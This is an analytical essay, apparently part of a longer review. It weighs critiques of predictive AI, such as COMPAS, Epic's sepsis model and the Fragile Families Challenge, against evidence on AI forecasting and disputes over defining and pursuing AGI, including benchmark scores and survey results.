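- **Perception**, such as recognizing faces or reading medical scans. Narayanan said that AI had already matched or passed human accuracy here, because these tasks have right answers that a system can learn from examples.
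- **Automating judgement**, such as filtering spam or grading essays. These systems were improving but would never be perfect, since reasonable people disagree about the answers.
- **Predicting social outcomes**, such as who will commit a crime or do well in a job. He called this group "fundamentally dubious".

He made the testable claim that AI predicts social outcomes little better than a person who adds up points for a few facts. His example was COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, using up to 137 facts about each defendant. A formula that used only age and number of previous offences was right 67% of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

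*AI Snake Oil*, the 2024 book by Narayanan and Kapoor, contrasts predictive AI, which forecasts what will happen to a person or case to guide a decision, with generative AI. They call the progress of generative AI "genuine and remarkable" but its products "immature, unreliable, and prone to misuse". Predictive AI, they write, "often does not work at all", and they don't expect it to improve much. In one of their cases, an insurer used an algorithm that estimated an 85-year-old American woman could leave care after 17 days. On day 17 she was in severe pain and could not push a walker without help, but the insurer stopped paying.

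Their complaints about generative AI mostly concern how companies sell it and how people use it. The New Republic's *AI Scams Are the Point*, a critical review of the book, mentions invented answers, fake pornographic images of real people, and badly paid workers who label data. Better models could reduce invented answers, but they would make fake images more convincing and would not help the workers. The book also accepts that chatbots form internal representations of the world, which *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* denied.

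### Seven recurring flaws

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest version of the argument against predictive AI. It uses "predictive optimization" to mean using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, then making a decision about that individual based on the prediction. For example, a college does this if it trains a model to predict each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions. Training a model to copy admissions officers' past decisions doesn't count, because that automates their judgement instead of predicting an outcome.

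Wang and colleagues searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 applications that fitted the definition, and studied eight with serious consequences. They argue that all eight share seven flaws.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Setting higher bail because of a predicted risk of reoffending can make reoffending more likely |
| Developers predict something measurable in place of what matters | Optum's ImpactPro used the cost of patients' healthcare to stand for how much care they needed |
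| The training data differs from the cases in use | In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so courts detain too many people |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Some people commit crimes on the spur of the moment |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants |
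| People can't effectively challenge a decision | Defendants could not correct mistakes in the criminal records that COMPAS used |
| People change their behaviour to suit the system | A proposed kidney-transplant score would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys |

The flaw about groups is partly arithmetic. Suppose a tool labels people "high risk" or "low risk", and its labels are equally reliable in two groups of 100 people: half of those labelled high-risk reoffend, as do a tenth of those labelled low-risk. The tool labels 60 people high-risk in group A and 20 in group B. Of the 66 people in group A who don't reoffend, 30 were labelled high-risk, or 45%. In group B it is 10 of 82, or 12%. People who don't reoffend are therefore almost four times as likely to be labelled high-risk in group A. Any tool whose labels are equally reliable in both groups will have this kind of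 problem if the groups reoffend at different rates, unless its predictions are perfect.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems should count as illegitimate until their developers show otherwise. But in a February 2023 draft, they rated the evidence as only partial or circumstantial for 34 of the 56 combinations of system and flaw, often because companies had published so little. That secrecy is a good reason to make developers prove their claims, but it doesn't show that the tools fail. Several of the flaws also affect decisions made without software. Hiring managers can't measure future job performance either, and candidates rehearse for interviews.

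### A correct prediction and a wasted place

The gap between predicting and deciding is the least obvious of the flaws. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with students at risk of dropping out, and some invented numbers make the problem clearer. A college has one place left on a tutoring programme. Its model correctly gives Ana an 80% chance of leaving and Ben a 60% chance, so the college offers the place to Ana. But she is leaving because her family is moving to another city, and tutoring makes no difference. Ben is failing mathematics, and tutoring would have cut his risk to 30%.

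To choose well, the college needs to know how much each student's chances would change with tutoring. Past dropout records don't show this, so the college would probably have to run an experiment. Liu, Barocas and colleagues add in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* that there are usually several ways to help a person, and that predicting the outcome may not show which to use.

Jon Kleinberg and other economists and computer scientists had argued that many policy problems avoid this difficulty. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain and its benefit is obvious. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real policy problem like this. That seems too strict, since some problems come close. If doctors knew which patients were developing a dangerous infection, for example, they would have a good idea of what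 to do.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best evidence that life outcomes are hard to predict comes from a competition that Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. Narayanan was one of the many co-authors. The organizers used data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. They gave researchers 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine, along with six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. Researchers had to predict those outcomes for the other half, and 160 teams made valid submissions.

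The organizers scored the predictions with a measure called R²:

R² = 1 − (the model's total squared error ÷ the total squared error from always guessing the average)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. Narayanan thought most people would expect a score between 0.5 and 0.8. The best submissions scored about 0.2 for the child's school grades and the household's material hardship. They scored about 0.05 for the child's grit, eviction, and whether the child's main carer lost a job or took part in job training. Even an R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about 11% compared with guessing the average.

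The organizers also built a simple model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education when the child was born, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The best submissions were only slightly better than this model, and many were worse. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and all the teams tended to go wrong on the same families, which suggests that their methods were not the main problem.

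But the competition tested six outcomes in one dataset, and Salganik and colleagues warn that predictions might be more accurate for other outcomes or with other data. The teams were given the outcomes for only about 2,100 families, far fewer than the number of variables, which makes it hard for complex methods to find reliable patterns.

A low R² can also hide useful information about rare events. Suppose that a tenth of families have a 20% chance of eviction and the rest have a 3% chance. A model that gave every family the correct probability would have an R² of only about 0.06, even though it had identified a group with nearly seven times the risk of the others. How accurate a prediction needs to be depends on its use. A charity could sensibly offer the high-risk group advice on rent, but a landlord who refused to house them would be wrong about four families in every five.

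### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a medical records software company, sold hundreds of American hospitals a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They used the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan, covering 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 cases, according to McKnight's Senior Living.

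Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the main results. The model produced alerts for 18% of hospitalized patients, caught 33% of sepsis cases, and was right in 12% of its alerts. If the 18% applies to hospital stays, the approximate numbers are:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 840 | 6,080 | 6,920 |
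| No alert | 1,710 | 29,820 | 31,530 |
| Total | 2,550 | 35,900 | 38,450 |

Staff would have received about seven false alarms for every correct one, and no warning for two thirds of the cases. The model's alerts were right 12% of the time, less than twice the rate of about 7% expected from alerting patients at random.

Epic had claimed an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance. Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level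 Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the same model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

Later results for Epic's sepsis model count against the view that such tools won't improve. Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals could adjust using their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it performed better than the old version at every site. When it was set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. At Michigan the figure was 13%, so the proportion of false alarms was about the same as for the old version in 2021, but the new version caught almost twice the share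 of cases. This comparison is rough because the two studies defined and selected cases differently.

Most alerts were still wrong, and the researchers did not test whether the new version saved lives. They also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, and these patients made up 30% of the cases at Michigan. But better design and local data helped. This suggests that Wang and colleagues were too pessimistic about technical fixes when they used Epic's first model as an example of the limits to prediction. It doesn't refute Narayanan's claim about social outcomes, because an infection changes a patient's temperature and blood in ways that hospitals already measure.

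### Compared with human decisions

In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor compare predictive AI with perfection. He argues that it should be compared with the people who would otherwise decide, who are inconsistent and biased in ways that are hard to detect. Algorithms can also be reprogrammed, unlike parole boards. When researchers found that a healthcare algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients because it predicted costs, they changed what it predicted and, by his account, effectively eliminated the bias.

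Research on bail supports him. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on past cases in New York City and simulated what would have happened if judges had followed it. They estimated that the city could have cut missed court appearances by up to 25% while jailing the same number of defendants, or jailed up to 42% fewer defendants without increasing missed appearances. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them, so the researchers inferred it from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released. Judges might also ignore the model's advice or follow it only for some defendants.

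Narayanan had already conceded much of this. In his 2019 slides, he noted that simple formulas often predict better than experts with years of experience, because different people give different answers to the same case. Inzlicht's example of a good algorithm is a weighted sum of grades, research experience and other criteria, which is close to the points system that Narayanan recommends. They agree that formulas can beat intuition but disagree about whether complicated machine learning adds enough to justify its cost and secrecy. The bail study alone can't settle that, because a model can easily beat judges without beating a formula that uses age and previous offences.

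Inzlicht also attacks the book's suggestion of lotteries by imagining a parole board that draws names from a hat. But as he admits in a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor propose partial lotteries, which choose at random among people who meet a minimum standard. They suggest them for decisions such as awarding college places and research grants, and in their paper with Wang they say lotteries may not suit bail. An employer that used a partial lottery to choose among hundreds of qualified applicants would at least be honest about how little anyone can predict.

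His argument is stronger when he says that somebody has to decide who gets an intensive-care bed, and that refusing to predict doesn't remove the choice. Wang and colleagues answer that institutions can sometimes change the choice instead. For example, a court that wants defendants to turn up can help them get there, an option that a model's risk ranking would not reveal.

### Who controls the system

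The New Republic's review of *AI Snake Oil* argues that by separating AI that works from AI that doesn't, Narayanan and Kapoor neglect who controls these systems and for what purpose. Police forces and border agencies may want a tool because it justifies what they already do, so proof that it predicts badly won't deter them. The review also mocks the book's remark that people who object to AI in hiring can choose not to apply to companies that use it.

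One of the book's own cases supports this objection. In 2013 the insurer Allstate proposed using AI to set prices in Maryland. People over 62 were heavily overrepresented among the customers who would have faced steep increases, possibly because they were less likely to shop around. The system would probably have raised revenue without losing many customers, as Allstate wanted, but Maryland rejected it as discriminatory. Testing the accuracy of its predictions would not have revealed that problem.

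Still, the review underrates the practical value of asking whether a tool works. A hospital that learns its sepsis alerts are mostly wrong has a reason to change them without first agreeing on a theory of power. Wang and colleagues left out wider criticisms of institutions because an individual official who buys software can't act on them and can easily ignore them. Narayanan also recognized that accurate systems can do harm, and said in his 2019 talk that face recognition was worrying because it was becoming so accurate.

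### Language models that screen applicants

In 2019, tools for predicting job performance and tools for generating text were different products. Now an employer can ask an LLM to rank résumés. The LLM is generative AI, but its task depends on the request. It applies a rule when it checks whether each applicant has a nursing licence, and automates judgement when it compares résumés with a job description. If the employer asks which applicants will still work there in two years, the model is predicting social outcomes, and almost all of the seven flaws apply.

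The distinction between predictive and generative AI therefore still applies to uses, but no longer to technologies. A better language model may read a résumé more accurately, identify relevant experience under an unfamiliar job title, and explain its ranking clearly. But it still can't predict from the résumé whether the applicant will get on with a manager or need to care for a sick parent. Applicants can also use LLMs to tailor their résumés to the job description, which makes the résumés less informative. And a rejected applicant or busy recruiter may take the model's plausible explanation as evidence that its prediction is right.

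### Language models that forecast events

Narayanan and Kapoor announced their research with Wang in a blog post called *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*. The title is now wrong as a statement about AI in general. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters still beat AI models, and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had matched "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

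Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce* lists contest questions on a wide range of public events, including the price of Brent crude oil, whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread to at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship. The leading systems use LLMs to gather news and data, work on different parts of a question and debate the answer. Their developers can also test them on past events by limiting them to information from before the event, which is impossible with people who remember the outcome.

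*Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI start-ups, compares such tournaments to exhibitions rather than strict head-to-head tests. With hundreds of entrants, luck also helps decide who comes first, but it can't easily explain three of the top five places together with the July result.

Predicting one person's life differs from forecasting the Cup's questions in several ways. The news contains a lot about oil prices and very little about whether a particular tenant will lose her job. An oil price or a count of infections also combines the actions of many people, so individual surprises partly cancel out. The Cup's questions had answers within months, while the Fragile Families teams predicted outcomes up to six years after most of their data ended. A tournament forecast has almost no effect on the oil price, but a judge who acts on a risk score changes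 the defendant's life and possibly the predicted outcome.

An AI wins the Cup by predicting better than its rivals, however unpredictable the events are. The Fragile Families organizers instead measured how close predictions came to the truth, and the best of 160 teams did not come very close. An AI could win a competition to predict evictions and still be wrong about most of the families it picked out. A more direct test of Narayanan's 2019 claim would be to give current models the Fragile Families data and see how far they beat the four-variable formula.

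Forecasting systems have the same problem as the college with one tutoring place. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Researchers there expected gradual improvement but thought the systems still trailed the best human forecasters on such questions. Even a good answer might not show cause and effect, because whatever decides the election could also move the market. A government choosing between two policies needs to know what each would change, and a record of predicting oil prices is weak evidence that a system can estimate those effects.

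## 2024–2026: Objections to AGI as a goal

Companies that claim to be close to AGI mean different things by the term, so there are no agreed rules for judging their claims. Critics had objected to this since Microsoft's researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. From 2024, some of them went further and argued that researchers should stop treating AGI as a goal.

### Four definitions and one system

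OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's contract with Microsoft seems to have used a financial test. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports that the two companies agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. The definition mattered commercially because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

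Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) replaces a single threshold for AGI with a scale. At level 1, "Emerging", a system does as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, across a wide range of non-physical tasks. At level 2, "Competent", it matches at least the median skilled adult. Higher levels require performance at the 90th percentile, then the 99th, then better than any human. The paper placed ChatGPT at level 1.

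*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. Its co-authors include Gary Marcus, an LLM sceptic, and Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

These definitions give different verdicts on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025:

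| Definition | Requirement | Is GPT-5 AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | No |
| Reported Microsoft contract | Can generate $100 billion in profits | No |
| *Levels of AGI* | A place on a scale of five levels | Yes, at least "Emerging AGI" |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Scores 100% on ten abilities | No, it scores 57% |

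Hendrycks and colleagues published the 57% themselves, and the other verdicts follow from the wording of each definition. Definitions that give the same verdict on GPT-5 could still give different verdicts on later systems. OpenAI might pass the profit test by selling more subscriptions to the same model, while a far more capable system that its developer gave away would fail it. Hendrycks and colleagues reject profit-based tests for a similar reason, since the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

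### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues chose their ten abilities using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing a century of results from human cognitive tests. Each ability is worth ten points.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
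| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Ten of the 30 points separating the models came from vision and hearing, for which GPT-4 scored nothing, and thirteen came from mathematics and reasoning. Both models missed most of the points available for speed. They read, wrote and calculated quickly but got nothing for tasks such as reacting to a signal or drawing circles with a mouse, and few people would judge someone's intelligence by their skill with a mouse.

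Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90% on speed earns nine points towards AGI even if it can't retain anything new from one session to the next, and he doubts that such a system could count as generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues had conceded most of this. They warned that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a form of "amnesia", and recommended publishing the ten scores alongside the total. But publishing the scores doesn't fix the total, because adding them assumes that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another, whereas multiplying them would have given both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero.

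A further difficulty is deciding what counts as part of the system. Developers often compensate for a model's poor memory by putting a whole codebase into its prompt or connecting it to a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create a brittle illusion of general ability. They have good reason to test the model on its own, since a long prompt requires a lot of computation and may not work for a task that takes weeks. However, an employer who wants the work done might not care whether the memory is in the model's weights or in a file.

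### Values inside the definitions

In *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart argued that better measurement would not settle all disagreements about AGI. They sorted existing definitions of AGI and human-level AI by their assumptions, and argued that many present social and political choices as technical ones. Someone who defines AGI by economically valuable work, for example, has decided that paid work matters most. That definition counts childcare by a nanny but not the same care by a parent at home. The paper drew on feminist and social science research to argue that people affected by AI should help decide which abilities are worth building.

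Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' argument explains why definitions of AGI differ, but a definition that contains a value judgement can still be useful. The concept of health, which they use as a comparison, contains one too, and doctors can still measure blood pressure. They want people to argue openly about the values involved and don't propose abolishing such concepts.

### Six traps

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* developed this into an argument about how researchers choose goals. The computer scientist Talia Ringer brought a large group together in spring 2023 to write a critique of AGI, Blili-Hamelin recalled in an interview for *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (Hendrix, 2025). The resulting paper, which has 16 authors including Margaret Mitchell, was presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. It describes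 six "traps" that make it harder to choose good goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the first trap the illusion of consensus: people use the same word and assume that they share a goal. Salvaggio (2025), one of the co-authors, gives an example in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*. During a conversation between the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, the meaning of AGI shifted from systems that could do anything a person could do at a computer, to "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems", to systems that could replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. A government preparing for mass unemployment would need to know which of these to expect. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that privacy and fairness are disputed concepts too, so they object to hiding the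 disagreement rather than to the disagreement itself.

Another trap is "supercharging bad science". If nobody has said what would count as progress towards AGI, researchers can interpret almost any result as progress after the fact. The paper's examples include a study that treated a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination". Salvaggio compares this to concluding that a bridge understands gravity because it bears weight. But Blili-Hamelin said in the interview that every problem in this part of the paper exists independently of AGI. Dropping the term would therefore leave most of the bad science in place. For example, writing the flawed programming tests that OpenAI audited did not require a theory of AGI.

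People can also presume that a goal is value-neutral. Here the paper cites "universal intelligence", a mathematical definition that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, published with Marcus Hutter in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

In this formula, π is the system and μ is an environment it can act in. V is the system's expected reward there, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The formula adds up the weighted rewards across all computable environments. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so one that needs ten more bits than another counts about a thousandth as much. A simple puzzle therefore counts for vastly more than a hospital ward. This weighting reflects a choice about which abilities matter, though it may be a sensible one for a theorist.

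"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" uses "goal lottery" for the success of goals because of money or luck instead of merit. The paper's examples include OpenAI's economic definition of AGI and the pursuit of top benchmark scores, which bring researchers attention even when the benchmark poorly reflects real use. The paper also points out that most researchers neglected neural networks for decades, for reasons that turned out to be misguided. That history supports keeping several lines of research open, but it doesn't count especially against AGI. AGI was an unfashionable goal when DeepMind's founders adopted it in 2010, and a field that tolerated only well-justified goals might have excluded it.

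"Generality debt" means putting off decisions by relying on a system's expected flexibility. Salvaggio's example is expanding energy use now in the hope that AGI will later solve climate change. According to the paper, researchers use "generality" in at least eight ways, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it accepts, and its performance on tasks absent from its training. A company can make a system more general in one of these ways without improving it in the others.

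The last trap is "normalized exclusion". Salvaggio notes that labour unions have had little say in AGI, although most of its promoters expect it to transform labour. Other disciplines can lose influence too, since a system that supposedly matches every expert gives its developers a reason not to consult any. Bender (2026) makes a similar complaint about the phrase "domain expert" in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, a lecture to humanities scholars. She argues that the phrase implies computer science is general and objective and every other field is a speciality, when knowing how to automate things is just one more kind of expertise.

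### The proposed alternative

The paper recommends that researchers state specific goals, pursue many goals by many methods, and include more communities and disciplines in choosing them. In the interview, Margaret Mitchell gave the example of an assistive technology company where she used to work. The goal there was to help particular people, and AGI was irrelevant. A team like that can ask its users whether the product helps, without waiting for a definition of intelligence.

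Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that better definitions wouldn't fix the problem, though they acknowledge that *Levels of AGI* avoids some of the traps. They give two reasons. The first is that people usually adopt AGI as a goal because they want a single vision for the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. The second is that the word has acquired so many utopian and dystopian associations that researchers can't control how others use it, however carefully they define it. The second reason is stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues defined their terms at length, but a newspaper could still report that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI, as if the remaining points were the same size and equally hard to gain.

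The paper's weakest part is its replacement for AGI. If the field needs a unifying goal, it proposes "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as vague as AGI. OpenAI's charter already promises that AGI will benefit all of humanity, and OpenAI's critics don't find that reassuring. The paper's recommendation to be specific would be more useful here, because everyone can see whether a goal like "reduce missed sepsis cases by half" has failed.

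### The TESCREAL argument

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue that a family of overlapping movements motivates much of the race to build AGI. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Some of these movements want to use technology to enhance human beings, some expect machines to improve themselves beyond human control, and some give great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future.

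Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements inherited the habit of ranking people by intelligence, and that their promise of utopia helps AGI companies attract money and staff while the harms fall on other people. The movements and the companies are linked through people such as Jaan Tallinn, who invested early in both DeepMind and Anthropic and has spent years funding work on the risks of advanced AI.

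Defenders of these movements reply that this criticism attacks the origins and associations of ideas without showing that the ideas are false. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also pioneered statistical correlation and regression, and researchers rightly continue to use both. Whether a machine could match people across most tasks depends on the machine, not on its investors' beliefs. The reply is correct when applied to the claim that AGI is possible, but less effective when applied to motives. If a company asks the public to trust its judgement about what benefits humanity, the public has reason to ask what its leaders believe about humanity's purpose.

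The movements also disagree about what to do. The Future of Life Institute, which has close ties to several of them, organized the 2023 letter asking labs to pause, while others who hoped for the same distant future wanted to go faster. Gebru and Torres answer that both sides treat AGI as the most important event in history. Even if they do, beliefs that lead some people to build AGI and others to try to stop it explain only part of the race. Many of the companies that joined after ChatGPT would probably have done so for the prospect of enormous profits alone.

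Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues repeat the point that nobody can specify standard operating conditions for a "universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment". Gebru and Torres conclude that developers should build systems with a defined purpose. A hospital or law firm with the time and expertise can still test a general model on its own work before using it, but this doesn't help the millions of people who use a chatbot for purposes that its developer never examined.

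### What AI researchers told the AAAI

Critics often support their doubts about AGI with a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The survey is part of AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research by a panel of 24 experienced researchers. The survey had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. Two thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America.

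Salvaggio quotes the first two of these results, and The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* gives the others:

- 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.
- 77% preferred to prioritize AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits "over the direct pursuit of AGI".
- 82% thought that the public should control AGI systems developed by private companies.
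- 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place.

The first result is about whether scaling will lead to AGI, not when AGI will arrive. A researcher could expect scaling to fail and still expect a new technique to produce AGI within five years, so Salvaggio's headline, that most researchers don't believe AGI is imminent, goes beyond the answers he quotes. The phrase "current AI approaches" also became ambiguous almost immediately. While the panel worked, between summer 2024 and spring 2025, developers were beginning to rely heavily on reinforcement learning with checkable tasks. Some respondents may have counted this as a current approach, and others as the new idea they thought was missing.

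Few companies would accept the choice in the second question. OpenAI and Anthropic would each say that they are pursuing both very capable AI and an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. Hardly anyone favours an unacceptable balance, yet, surprisingly, 23% chose the other answer. The result shows that most respondents did not put AGI above everything else, but not that they rejected it as a goal.

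The respondents also chose whether to take part and which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI in robots and other physical bodies, a section where the report warns of the resulting bias. So the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed the scepticism to "a panel of hundreds" of researchers, which confuses the panel of 24 with the survey respondents.

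Among respondents who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half of a system's techniques to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and logic. LLM developers had mostly worked on the opposite assumption. The survey is good evidence that many academic researchers in early 2025 doubted that assumption, but much weaker evidence about whether it was correct. The respondents may also have had different definitions of AGI in mind. If so, the survey, which critics of AGI favour, would itself be an example of what they call the illusion of consensus.

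### Reasons to keep the term

Defenders of the term "AGI" can point out that a single model now does work that once required several separate systems. "More general" accurately describes that change, even if nobody can say where it ends. The critics' eight meanings of generality make the claim less precise but not false, because models have improved in several of those respects at once.

Vague goals have also guided good science. Biologists adopted the word "gene" in 1909, more than forty years before they knew what genes were made of, and the search for the answer was very productive. But early geneticists could already predict how often a trait would appear in the next generation of peas, and test those predictions. Researchers have not derived predictions of that kind from the term AGI, and the useful tests in this field have come from people who pursued narrower goals.

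A third argument is that governments need the term for planning. They can't wait for philosophers to agree on what intelligence is before they consider what would happen if software could do most office work, and "AGI" is the word that people recognize. Hendrix quotes Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, telling President Trump in January 2025 that AGI would arrive "very, very soon". An official who heard that would reasonably want to know what to prepare for.

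Officials would be better served by several terms than by "AGI" alone. Hendrycks and colleagues list other kinds of AI that matter for policy and could arrive before or after AGI. "Pandemic AI" could engineer and produce a dangerous new pathogen, "Cyberwarfare AI" could run sophisticated attacks on power grids, and "Replacement AI" could do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. These names are as dramatic as "AGI", but each suggests different precautions and a different test. A model could seriously endanger power grids while scoring zero for long-term memory. Although Hendrycks and colleagues think AGI may be the most significant technology in history, their list has the kind of specificity that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend.

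### Claims that AGI has arrived

Some researchers think AGI already exists. In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who both worked at Google, published the essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They called for "a multidimensional scorecard, not a single yes/no proposition", although their title is a yes/no claim. In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in a comment in *Nature* that AI had reached human-level intelligence.

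In her lecture eight days later, Bender objected to the comment as a new instance of an argument Agüera y Arcas had made in 2021, when he compared LLMs to Deafblind people. He had cited Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child, to argue that people can form concepts without any particular sense. Bender replied that he couldn't show that language models have inner lives or relationships, as people do. She argued that the comparison therefore likens disabled people to something plainly not human, specifically because of their disability.

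She is right that the comparison with Keller can demean people, and it is also a poor argument for what a text-only system can learn. Keller understood that words stood for things when her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other. Touch, a body and a patient teacher gave her a great deal of grounding. However, someone can use her case to show that concepts don't require sight without claiming that she resembled a computer in other ways. Objecting to this one comparison also doesn't settle whether current models match people across most tasks, which depends on what they can do and on which of the competing definitions of AGI one accepts.

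Seven months later, the case of GPT-6 Astra showed how much a verdict can also depend on test conditions. The test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so it must work out the rules and the goal by acting. It follows François Chollet's idea of AGI as the ability to learn new skills efficiently. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that people can solve all of its environments. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best leading model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July.

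In September the foundation published two scores for Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects the model to the test. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other companies' models, because those models were tested under the same conditions.

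Both scores are valid, but the lower one is more useful for choosing between models, and the higher one shows what OpenAI's technology can do with suitable software. How to interpret the 37-point gap, like the zero for long-term memory, depends on whether the software around a model counts as part of the system. If it does, Astra matched people on this test. Otherwise, the model missed more than a third of the available points, though even that result was far better than any leading model had managed six months earlier.

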